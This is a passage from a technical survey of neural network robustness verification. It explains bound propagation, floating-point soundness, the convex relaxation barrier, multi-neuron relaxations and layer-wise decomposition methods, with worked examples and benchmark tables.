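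According to LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, the DeepPoly analysis from *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019) is equivalent. The main choice in all these methods is α, the slope of the lower line. DeepPoly uses either 0 or 1 for each neuron. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use the slope of the triangle's top side, u/(u − l), which is 0.5 in the example. With this choice, one backward pass through a slightly modified network computes the bound. The pass takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training, and Wong and Kolter used it to train a digit classifier with a certified error below 5.8% for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the two slopes differ could increase the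 size of the perturbations they certified by up to 26%.

A newer version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient descent. In the small network, starting from α = 0.5, gradient descent would move α toward 0.25 and lower the bound from 0.175 toward 0.1375. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the descent can stop at any time. Wong and Kolter show that the slopes are the only free choices in the dual, so if the ranges l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the LP's optimum. LeCates and Wu note that α-CROWN underlies the top two verifiers in two recent competitions.

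Salman and colleagues measured how much precision the fast methods lose. They trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on images altered by attacks. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, solving all the LPs proved that at most 61.6% of test images were vulnerable, while Wong and Kolter's fast bounds gave a looser limit of 71.3%. When they trained the same architecture with Wong and Kolter's method, the LPs gave a limit of 17.2% and the fast bounds gave 18.3%. The training method therefore made far more difference than solving the LPs. On the attack-trained network, even the LP limit was far from tight, because a separate triangle for each neuron can't describe how neurons vary together.

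### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. For example, evaluated from left to right in standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate real certificates. They tested the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on digit and object classifiers run with five standard software implementations. They adjusted the brightness of 64 images until the verifier only just certified the network's robustness, then searched the certified neighbourhoods for misclassified images. The search succeeded for 82 of the 320 combinations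 of image and implementation.

Relaxed bounds did better in this test. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones, so its bounds were loose enough to cover the rounding errors. In the small network, the LP bound of 0.1375 is 0.0125 above the exact one, while a single rounding error for numbers of this size is about 10⁻¹⁷ in 64-bit arithmetic. Larger networks accumulate many more errors, but with ordinary training these usually remain small compared with the looseness of the bounds.

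This margin does not protect against someone who designs the network to defeat the verifier. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN issued a false certificate. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors inside the mixed-integer solver, which bound-propagation verifiers don't use. Szász and colleagues instead exploited differences between the ideal network and the deployed one. They built networks whose behaviour changed with the precision or order of operations on the computer running them. All eight verifiers they tested, including DeepPoly and several based on CROWN, missed the altered behaviour in at least some of these networks. A company that certifies a network it trained itself is at less risk from such attacks than one that accepts a network from an untrusted supplier.

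A simple precaution is to certify a slightly larger perturbation than necessary. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify small errors by an arbitrary amount. They discuss several stronger remedies:

- **Exact arithmetic.** A solver can work with fractions and avoid rounding altogether. This is likely to be slow, and the certificate would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which the standard software doesn't offer.
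- **Directed rounding.** The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own errors can only loosen the result. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, describe their bound-propagation system, DeepZ, as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic. Covering the deployed network's errors as well requires knowing how it performs its calculations, and a faster algorithm or lower precision can invalidate the analysis.
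- **Quantized networks.** If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, the software can round each result to the nearest permitted value and thereby remove the small errors.

Weak duality makes directed rounding easier to apply to an LP. As in Gokavarapu's proposal, the certifier takes the multipliers from an ordinary solver. It then adjusts them to meet the two conditions exactly and recomputes only the final sum with directed rounding. If the solver returned α = 0.24 for the small network instead of the best value, 0.25, the recomputed bound would still be valid, but it would be 0.138 rather than 0.1375.

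Szász and colleagues suggest that verifiers use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the computer that will run the network. Bound propagation would then be sound for that computer, as long as the computer's order of operations never changes. Many systems vary the order because they run operations in parallel. Szász and colleagues do not offer a working verifier of this kind, and LeCates and Wu state that their tool's guarantees, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only up to floating-point rounding.

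## Why neuron-by-neuron relaxations stay loose

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but an LP with one triangle per neuron can still be far from exact. This is because each neuron may take any value in its own triangle, even if the network could not produce those values together.

The two hidden neurons of the small network share their inputs, so they show the problem. For inputs within 0.1 of (0, 0), y1 = a + 0.5b and y2 = −0.5a + b each range from −0.15 to 0.15. But y1 reaches its extremes only at the corners where a and b are equal, and y2 only at the corners where they have opposite signs. At every corner one of them is ±0.15 and the other is ±0.05, so |y1| + |y2| is never more than 0.2. Suppose a later layer computes

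s = x1 + x2 − 0.5(y1 + y2).

Since max(0, y) − 0.5y equals 0.5|y|, the exact maximum of s is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The top sides of the triangles are x1 ≤ 0.5y1 + 0.075 and x2 ≤ 0.5y2 + 0.075, which give only s ≤ 0.15. The LP reaches this value at a = b = 0 by setting both outputs to 0.075, although the true outputs there are zero. The ranges can't be tightened to close this gap, because l and u are already exact.

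### How much precision the best LPs lose

Salman and colleagues used 22 years of processor time to test whether better algorithms for neuron-by-neuron relaxation could produce tight bounds. Their strongest method tightens every neuron's range by LP before bounding the output. They compared it with Wong and Kolter's fast bounds, with PGD attacks, and with a mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem.

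The table shows limits on the percentage of test images that are misclassified or vulnerable, for digit classifiers with one or two hidden layers. An attack gives a lower limit, the LPs and fast bounds give upper limits, and the mixed-integer solver gives both.

| Hidden layers and training | δ | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best LPs | Fast bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
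| 2 × 100, on attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| 2 × 100, on attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| 1 × 500, on attacked images | 0.1 | 11.5 | 14.4 to 30.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
| 2 × 100, Wong and Kolter's method | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

In the first four rows, solving all the LPs closes only a small part of the gap. The mixed-integer solver certified many images that the LPs could not, so weak attacks cannot explain the rest. In the network with a single hidden layer, interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges for the neurons, so no error can build up from layer to layer. The LP limit is still at least 29 percentage points too high, and the only remaining cause is that the relaxation treats each neuron separately.

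Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation that each method could certify. They used ten images of digits and ten of objects, and added convolutional networks. For digit classifiers with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified one. For digit classifiers trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the ratio was below 1.5. For object classifiers, it was between 1.5 and 2. Some of each gap may come from the attack failing to find smaller perturbations that would have succeeded.

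### What the barrier covers

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. For ReLU networks, it is the bound from an LP that gives each neuron its own triangle and takes every range [l, u] from an LP of the same kind. Interval arithmetic, DeepPoly, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method can't give a tighter bound. Methods that start from the Lagrangian dual of the exact problem can't either, even though they never explicitly replace a ReLU with a triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from this dual equals the LP's optimum when both use the same ranges.

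The barrier does not apply to branch and bound, which makes neurons stable by splitting. It also doesn't apply to linear inequalities that involve more than one neuron's input and output, or to semidefinite relaxations, which are convex programs that take more computation but can describe products of neuron values. The barrier limits how tight the bounds on a given network can be, but not what training can achieve. Salman and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic, despite its loose bounds, had helped others train networks with some of the best certified accuracies of the time.

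Zhao and colleagues write that α-CROWN matches the barrier but cannot break it, whereas Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Fast and Complete* that it can give tighter bounds than an LP. These statements are compatible because they refer to different LPs. Xu and colleagues compare α-CROWN with an LP that takes l and u from a fast method and keeps them fixed, while α-CROWN computes l and u itself, using slopes that it can keep adjusting. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN optimizes only the output bounds, so it tightens hidden neurons' ranges only through their effect on the output.

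In the small network, the best slope gave 0.1375, below the 0.14375 from the LP with the interval range for y3, because optimizing the slope also tightens that range. Tightening the range by LP gave 0.1375 too, and α-CROWN can't get below this barrier. Each α-CROWN range comes from a feasible dual solution, so it is at least as wide as the range from the corresponding LP, and wider ranges only enlarge the triangles in later layers.

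In practice, α-CROWN may not reach the barrier. Optimizing all the slopes together is a non-convex problem, and giving every hidden neuron its own set of slopes creates very many variables. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore shares slopes among neurons in the same layer. When Xu and colleagues built a new LP from the ranges that α-CROWN had improved, the LP's bound was slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

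### Using all of a neuron's inputs

A triangle describes a ReLU only in terms of its pre-activation. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead describe it in terms of every input to its weighted sum. For the first hidden neuron of the small network, the top side of the triangle is x1 ≤ 0.5a + 0.25b + 0.075. Their formula replaces it with two inequalities:

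- x1 ≤ 0.75a + 0.075
- x1 ≤ 0.25a + 0.5b + 0.075

Both inequalities hold at the four corners of the input square. They also hold everywhere inside it, because a ReLU of a weighted sum is convex and so can't rise above a plane that is at or above it at every corner. The triangle's top side is the average of the two inequalities, so it is weaker than one of them wherever they differ.

The earlier LP for y3 reached its maximum at (0.1, 0.05), where y1 is 0.125 but the triangle allows x1 to be 0.1375. The triangle allows this because y1 = 0.125 could be a weighted average of 0.15 and −0.15. But y1 equals −0.15 only when a = −0.1, and an average that included such a run would have a below 0.1. The second new inequality accounts for this and gives x1 ≤ 0.125 at this point. With both inequalities in the LP, the maximum of y3 falls from 0.1375 to 0.125. The bound on the output is then exact, without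 splitting or integer variables.

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the inequality most violated by a given LP solution in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their verifier OptC2V starts with the triangles and solves the LP, then adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves again, for three rounds. Their faster verifier, FastC2V, uses one new inequality per neuron in bound propagation. Ross Anderson and others on the team had earlier developed a mixed-integer encoding whose LP relaxation is equally tight, but it needs an extra variable for each neuron.

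The tests covered seven image classifiers, using the first 1,000 test images for each. FastC2V verified more images than the full set of triangle LPs on six of the seven networks. On the slowest network, it verified 392 images at an average of 57 seconds each, while the LPs verified 307 at 47 minutes each. OptC2V verified more images than either method on every network, and took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the triangle LPs.

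These inequalities are the tightest possible for one neuron if its inputs can vary independently, as they can in the first hidden layer when the input region is a box. In deeper layers, the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons and depend on one another, so the relaxation still loses information.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Even in the first layer, the new inequalities don't improve the bound on s. At a = b = 0 they still allow x1 and x2 to be 0.075 each. Removing this combination takes an inequality that contains both outputs:

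x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5(y1 + y2) + 0.1

It gives s ≤ 0.1, the exact bound. The constant 0.1 comes from checking the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. In each one, s is a linear function of a and b whose maximum over the input square is 0.1. If the four maxima differed, the valid constant would be the largest. With k neurons there are 2ᵏ combinations, so verifiers use small groups. The 2019 verifier kPoly and its successor PRIMA generate joint inequalities for groups throughout the network.

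Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, save time by choosing only one small group at a time:

1. DeepPoly computes a range for every neuron.
2. A scoring rule, adapted from the rules that choose neurons for splitting in branch and bound, picks two or three unstable neurons in one layer.
3. The verifier writes inequalities like the one above, in which each neuron's term has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. There are 4 such patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.
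4. It bounds the constant of each inequality for every combination of active and inactive neurons, and keeps the loosest result.
5. It adds the inequalities to LPs that tighten the neurons' ranges, and repeats the process up to ten times.

In a small worked example, the aim is to prove that the output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is too loose to prove this. Joint inequalities for two neurons raise the bound to 0.1, which proves it.

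Shmuel and Katz added this method to the verifier Marabou and tried 344 robustness questions about small digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes each. It solved 301, compared with 202 when Marabou used only DeepPoly. A full version, which generated joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, solved 94 because it usually ran out of time. On one network, though, the full version solved all 36 questions and the partial version solved 29. The partial version took 619 seconds on average and DeepPoly 751, but each average covers only the questions that method solved. The experiments don't include PRIMA or α,β-CROWN, so they show an improvement to Marabou but don't establish a new state of the art.

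Tjandraatmadja and colleagues and *Beta-CROWN* tested the same digit classifier on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 0.026 per pixel. Together, their results show how far other methods had passed the barrier by 2021:

| Method | Images verified | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 |
| Triangle LPs for every neuron | 201 | 50.5 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 137 |
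| kPoly | 441 | 307 |
| PRIMA | 510 | 159 |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 699 | 102 |
| Images on which attacks failed | 842 | – |

The times come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful. β-CROWN extends α-CROWN with multipliers that account for the splits made during branch and bound. Each subproblem uses the ordinary neuron-by-neuron relaxation, but a graphics processor can solve so many of them that β-CROWN verified more images than the tighter relaxations did. On this network, it also used most of its allotted time to compute some of the ranges with a mixed-integer solver. On a small convolutional digit classifier, it verified 72.7% of images in an average of 7 seconds each, and attacks showed that no sound method could verify more than 73.2%.

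Semidefinite relaxations did worse than β-CROWN in *Beta-CROWN*'s comparison. On a convolutional digit classifier trained on attacked images, one semidefinite method verified 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN verified 70.5% in about 21 seconds per image.

### Limits of any convex relaxation

Theorists have asked which functions a network can compute while a given relaxation still bounds it exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that, for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, some network computes the function and can be bounded exactly with DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation. Interval arithmetic does not have this property. Multi-neuron relaxations extend the result to every piecewise linear function of one input, using a single-layer network.

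The triangle does not give an exact bound even for the maximum of two inputs, a and b. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the network b + relu(a − b) as an example, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle gives the bound relu(a − b) ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.5, which allows an output of 1.5 when a = b = 1, although the exact maximum is 1. The earlier work on expressivity had shown that every ReLU network for this function has this problem. The inequality relu(a − b) ≤ 1 − b, which the formula of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also produces, gives the exact bound. Mao and colleagues class it as a multi-neuron inequality because it contains b separately from a − b.

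Their main result is that joint relaxation has a barrier of its own. Suppose a relaxation gives the tightest convex description of each entire layer, however many neurons that involves. Take inputs a and b between −1 and 1, and let

u1 = relu(−a − 1.5b − 0.5) and u2 = relu(−a + 1.5b − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which several ReLUs can do exactly. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex description of its outputs must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the final output would be 0. But whenever u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2a − 1, which is at most 1, so the first layer can't produce (1, 1) and the network's true minimum output is 1. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

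Describing several layers at once removes this barrier only if the description covers the whole network. If it covers any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, Mao and colleagues insert, between the two parts of the example, layers that copy their input. The relaxation can then no longer relate the two parts directly, and the error returns. Mao and colleagues formalized all their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

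A relaxation can still become exact if the verifier changes the network or splits the input region. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent that a layer-by-layer joint relaxation bounds exactly, but constructing it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. Splitting the input region is more practical. Mao and colleagues also show that branch and bound never needs more subproblems in the worst case with the joint relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer, although each subproblem takes longer to solve. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the two-part split that minimizes the LP's error is NP-hard, so its method minimizes a worst-case estimate of the error instead.

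## Splitting the network into blocks

A certifier can make its task easier by simplifying the neurons (relaxation) and by cutting the network into blocks of consecutive layers (decomposition). In decomposition, it bounds the outputs of the first block and uses those bounds as the input region of the next, so each optimization problem contains only one block's ReLUs. The time needed to solve a problem exactly can grow exponentially with its number of ReLUs, so solving many small problems can take far less time than solving one large one.

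### Passing bounds from block to block

Suppose a block consists of layers s + 1 to t. The certifier already has a box for layer s, which is an interval for each of that layer's neurons. For each neuron in layer t, it solves two problems:

maximize, then minimize, the neuron's output, subject to

- x⁽ˢ⁾ lies in the box for layer s
- the weighted sums and ReLU constraints of layers s + 1 to t hold

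The two results are the endpoints of that neuron's interval, and the intervals together form the box for layer t. The first box is the input region, and the last one bounds the network's output.

These bounds can be proved valid by induction. The first box contains every permitted input. Suppose the box for layer s contains that layer's values for every permitted input. For any such input, the values the network computes in layers s to t satisfy all the block's constraints, so they are a feasible solution to each problem. Each neuron's value in layer t therefore lies between its minimum and maximum, so the box for layer t contains that layer's values for every permitted input. Repeating the argument for each block shows that the last box contains every possible output.

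The bounds must be valid but don't have to be exact, so the certifier can replace a block's ReLUs with triangle relaxations, or stop the solver early and use the bound it has proven so far. But each step relies on the one before, so one wrong interval in an early block can make the final certificate unsound.

The simplest decomposition cuts the network once. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Ising machines, specialized hardware that searches for the best setting of a limited number of binary variables. A conventional computer bounds the first part of the network with interval arithmetic or CROWN, and the Ising-based solver handles the rest. One of the paper's digit classifiers has hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, so cutting between them would reduce the number of binary variables from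 at most 96 to at most 32. Li and colleagues note that the split keeps the method sound but makes it incomplete.

### What a box leaves out

Splitting loses precision even if each block is solved exactly. In the small network, the two hidden neurons can form the first block and the output neuron the second. For inputs within 0.1 of (0, 0), solving the first block gives exact ranges of 0 to 0.15 for both relu(y1) and relu(y2). Maximizing relu(relu(y1) − relu(y2)) over these ranges in the second block gives 0.15, reached at relu(y1) = 0.15 and relu(y2) = 0.

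The box includes that pair because it records how large each value can be but not which values occur together. The network can't produce the pair, since the first value requires a = b = 0.1, where relu(y2) is 0.05. When relu(y2) is 0, relu(y1) is at most 0.125, which is also the exact bound on the output. Wang and colleagues therefore report a ratio of 1.2 for exact solving with this split, compared with 1.15 for an LP over the whole network.

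With blocks of only one layer, exact solving is the same as interval arithmetic. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how much this loosens the bounds when a network is linear. The exact half-width of each output's range is δ times the sum of the absolute values in that output's row of the product of the weight matrices. Interval arithmetic takes the absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative effects of the same input can't cancel.

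The small network is linear around (0.5, 0.5), where all its neurons are active. Input b reaches the output along two paths, with weights 0.5 and −1. Its real effect is the sum of these weights, −0.5, but using one-layer boxes adds their absolute values, which gives 1.5. Input a has path weights of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5 either way. The real half-width is therefore 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.2, while one-layer boxes give 0.1 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.3.

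This loss can grow with every cut. For example, suppose a network has ten layers of two neurons, and each layer rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees and adds constants large enough to keep both pre-activations positive. All the neurons are always active, so an LP over the whole network needs no relaxation and is exact. The ten rotations add up to one full turn plus 90 degrees, so if the inputs fill an upright square of width 0.2, the outputs do too.

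One-layer blocks give a much looser bound. After the first rotation the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next block treats every point in this box as reachable, so it rotates the whole box and encloses it in another that is √2 times wider still. After ten layers the box is 6.4 wide instead of 0.2, too wide by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32.

Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) describes the same rotation as a classical example from differential equations. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect for random rotations and reflections of n values. Each one-layer box is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the last, or 8 times for n = 100. After ten such layers, the last box would be about a billion times as wide as the first,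 while the exact range would be only about 8 times as wide.

Mao and colleagues prove that, for linear networks with random initial weights, one-layer boxes become exponentially looser as depth increases. Training with interval bounds reverses much of this loosening and can make the boxes almost exact, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other training methods barely improve the boxes, so certifying a network trained without interval bounds requires longer blocks.

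### Disjoint blocks and sliding windows

The blocks can be disjoint, with each layer in exactly one block. With blocks of three layers, the first covers layers 1 to 3 and the second covers layers 4 to 6. The ranges for layer 4 then depend only on the box for layer 3, so they are no tighter than those from interval arithmetic on that box.

A sliding window avoids this by encoding the preceding layers again for each new layer. With a window length of 3, the problems for layer 4 contain layers 2 to 4 and start from the box for layer 1. The problems for layer 5 contain layers 3 to 5 and start from the box for layer 2. For the first few layers, the problems contain all the preceding layers. The sliding window takes more computation, because most layers appear in the problems for three different layers, but it gives tighter ranges for the hidden neurons.

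Even with repeated encoding, splitting can greatly reduce the number of combinations to consider. In a network with ten layers of 20 neurons, all unstable, the range of a pre-activation in the last layer depends on the 180 ReLUs before it, which have about 10⁵⁴ combinations of active and inactive states. With a window length of 2, each problem about a pre-activation contains at most 20 ReLUs, which have about a million combinations, and there are at most 400 problems. Applying the ReLU to both ends of a pre-activation's range then gives the range of the neuron's output.

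Longer disjoint blocks are not always tighter. In the rotation example, a block of two layers turns the square by 90 degrees, so its output exactly fills an upright box. A block of three layers turns it by 135 degrees and widens the box by a factor of √2. Covering ten layers takes three such blocks and one single layer, and the final box is four times too wide.

A sliding window of three layers is exact here if each problem also includes the known ranges for the layers inside the window. For example, the window for layer 4 starts from the loose box for layer 1 but also contains layer 2, whose box is exact. After layer 2, two more rotations turn the square by 90 degrees. When the certifier keeps these ranges, lengthening the window only adds constraints, so it can't loosen the bounds as long as the solver finishes every problem.

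### "Divide and Slide"

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Divide and Slide*, combine sliding windows with relaxation. Two of them, Chao Huang and Qi Zhu, later worked with Wang on the global method, which adapts the same two ideas to pairs of runs. Their tool, LayR, tightens the range of each neuron in three stages:

1. **Intervals.** It computes ranges with interval arithmetic and with ERAN, a bound-propagation tool, and keeps the part that the two ranges share.
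2. **LP.** It encloses each activation function in a polygon, which is the usual triangle for an unstable ReLU, and tightens the ranges with linear programs.
3. **MILP.** It divides the ranges of selected neurons into segments, gives each segment its own smaller polygon, and uses binary variables to choose between them. Two segments that meet at zero describe a ReLU exactly. A curved function such as the sigmoid needs ever more segments for an ever closer fit.

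LayR goes through the network layer by layer, adds a segment to each selected neuron, and recomputes that neuron's range from the layers in its window. It then repeats the whole pass. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds are always valid, and that they converge to the exact ones as the number of segments grows if each problem includes all the preceding layers. A shorter window removes the guarantee of convergence, because extra segments can't restore the connections between values that the box has discarded.

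The experiments covered seven image classifiers with sigmoid activations or a mixture of ReLUs and sigmoids, using the first four test images for each. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01 in digit images and 0.001 in object images. The table shows how much LayR narrowed the initial range for the correct class's score.

| Network | Neurons | Window length | Range narrowed by | Time for refinement |
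|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers | 500 | 3 | 26–55% | 15–17 minutes |
| Digits, 7 layers | 700 | 3 | 10–57% | 16–44 minutes |
| Digits, 5 layers, convolutional | 14,966 | 3 | 28–32% | 50–51 minutes |
| Digits, 7 layers, convolutional | 20,962 | 3 | 53–60% | 3.0–3.6 hours |
| Digits, 10 layers, convolutional | 21,262 | 3 | 57–80% | 4.2–5.2 hours |
| Objects, 7 layers, convolutional | 32,082 | 3 | 29–32% | 3.6–4.2 hours |
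| Objects, 10 layers, convolutional | 87,394 | 2 | 2–4% | 1.9–2.9 hours |

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result in the last row to the shorter window, which they chose to keep the problems small. But that network is also by far the largest, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the window. In a separate test on the three convolutional digit classifiers, they varied only the window length, from one to three layers. Longer windows usually gave tighter ranges, but the running time rose steeply.

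Refinement without any integer variables worked well on the smallest convolutional network but did worse than the mixed-integer version on the two deeper ones.

LayR gave narrower ranges than another verifier, NNV, on all 12 inputs where both finished, but the difference varied widely. On the seven-layer digit classifier, LayR's range was 0.75 wide and NNV's was 14.13 for one image, while for another LayR's was 25.44 and NNV's was 28.44. NNV took 6 to 12 seconds per image on the two smallest networks, where LayR took 15 to 45 minutes. On the four largest networks, NNV did not finish within 24 hours.

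These experiments show how much LayR improved on other valid ranges, but they don't include exact ranges, so they don't show how loose LayR's ranges still are. They also don't separate the looseness caused by the window from the looseness caused by the neurons that LayR did not refine.

### Why a shorter window can win

Zhao and colleagues kept every integer variable in their bound-tightening experiments, so relaxation was not a source of error. They compared the version described earlier, which includes all the preceding layers in every problem, with a rolling-horizon version, which uses a sliding window. Both versions had 30 seconds per problem and passed their ranges to a final mixed-integer program for the whole network.

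The benchmark has 90 questions about digit classifiers with three, five or seven layers. Zhao and colleagues left out five because the α-CROWN software returned errors on them. The averages for the other 85 are:

| Source of the ranges | Unstable neurons | Width of range | First LP bound on the safety margin | Questions settled | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 269.4 | 53.5 | −577.91 | 61 | 346 |
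| All preceding layers | 102.1 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 79 | 202 |
| Rolling horizon | 101.8 | 12.4 | −24.77 | 80 | 155 |

The rolling horizon settled one more question than the version with all preceding layers and took almost a quarter less time. It also gave slightly narrower ranges because of the solver's 30-second time limit. When time runs out, the proven bound may be close to the optimum on a short problem but still far from it on a long one. If the solver had finished every problem, the longer ones would have given ranges at least as narrow, because they contain all the constraints of the shorter ones.

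For the small network, with the loose bounds of −1 and 1 from the earlier example, a whole-network solver that stops after its first linear program returns 0.78125. Solving the two one-layer blocks is trivial and gives 0.15. The whole-network solver would reach 0.125 if it kept running, so the shorter blocks help only when time is limited.

The final LP bound in the table is looser for the rolling horizon, −24.77 compared with −0.64, even though its ranges are narrower on average. The average range counts all neurons equally, but some affect the safety margin much more than others. The average LP bound is also sensitive to a few questions with very loose bounds. This LP is only the starting point for branch and bound, which can tighten a loose bound by splitting. Branch and bound took an average of 65 seconds with the rolling-horizon ranges and 81 seconds with the others.

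Zhao and colleagues used long windows in this experiment, with a length of 2 for three-layer networks, 3 for five layers and 5 for seven. In three-layer networks, the window covers everything up to the last hidden layer, so both versions solve the same problems. In the deeper networks, the versions differ only at the last hidden layer, where the rolling horizon leaves out the first layer of the network. The results support trimming the longest problems but provide little evidence about cutting a network into much shorter pieces.

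A test on a single question suggests that shorter blocks can fail. With a window length of 2, the method stabilized no neurons in the third and fourth hidden layers. With a length of 3, it stabilized almost as many as when it used all preceding layers. The certifier then settled the question within five minutes, although none of the complete verifiers in the competition had settled it.

The reported times also depend on a lot of hardware. Zhao and colleagues tightened the neurons of each layer in parallel on 512 processor threads, so the 90-second average for this stage could represent up to 13 hours of thread time. The α-CROWN ranges took about 5 seconds on one graphics processor. With a short time limit per question, the faster methods settled more questions, and the tighter ranges became worthwhile only with a longer limit.

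### Making the blocks agree

A box allows any combination of values within its bounds as input to the next block, including combinations that the previous block can't produce. Lagrangian decomposition penalizes those combinations. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) uses it to solve the LP relaxation of a whole network one layer at a time.

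For the small network, make the cut just before the hidden ReLUs. The first block computes y1 and y2 from the inputs. The second block has its own copies of these values, v1 and v2, each between −0.15 and 0.15. It passes them through the two triangles to get x1 and x2, and computes y3 = x1 − x2. In a real run, v1 = y1 and v2 = y2. The method drops this requirement and instead maximizes

y3 + ρ1(y1 − v1) + ρ2(y2 − v2),

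where the multipliers ρ1 and ρ2 can be any fixed numbers. In a real run both differences are zero, so the expression equals y3. Its maximum over all combinations is therefore at least the true maximum of y3, whichever multipliers the certifier chooses.

The two blocks no longer share any variables, so the certifier can solve them separately. The first maximizes ρ1·y1 + ρ2·y2 over the input square. The second maximizes x1 − ρ1·v1 over one triangle and −x2 − ρ2·v2 over the other. Each of these two maxima occurs at a corner of its triangle, so checking the three corners is enough.

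| ρ1 | ρ2 | First block | Second block | Bound on y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.075 | 0.1375 |

When both multipliers are zero, there is no penalty and the result is the box answer of 0.15. The best multipliers give 0.1375, the same as the LP over the whole network. Poor multipliers can give a looser bound than the box, but that bound is still valid.

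The certifier improves the multipliers by comparing the two copies of each value. If the second block's solution has a larger v1 than the first block's y1, the certifier raises ρ1. This penalizes large values of v1 and rewards large values of y1, which pushes the copies together. Bunel and colleagues apply this at every layer and develop a second algorithm that usually converges faster. The certifier can stop either algorithm at any time and still have a valid bound, which approaches the full LP's optimum if the algorithm keeps running.

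The calculations resemble forward and backward passes through the network, so a graphics processor can handle hundreds of these problems at once. Bunel and colleagues tested the method inside branch and bound on three object classifiers, with a limit of one hour per question. On the deepest network, a standard LP solver left 54% of questions unanswered and took an average of 3,007 seconds, while their faster algorithm left 6.8% unanswered and averaged 385 seconds. Their algorithm worked through more than five times as many subproblems on average, so the gain came from speed rather than tighter bounds. The LP solver ran on only one processor core.

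Lagrangian decomposition removes the loss caused by the cuts but not by the triangles. It also needs a range for every neuron before it starts. Bunel and colleagues get these ranges from interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's fast bounds. If the ranges are loose, the method converges to a loose LP bound. Restoring the exact ReLUs inside these one-layer blocks would not help, because the corners of each triangle already lie on the ReLU.

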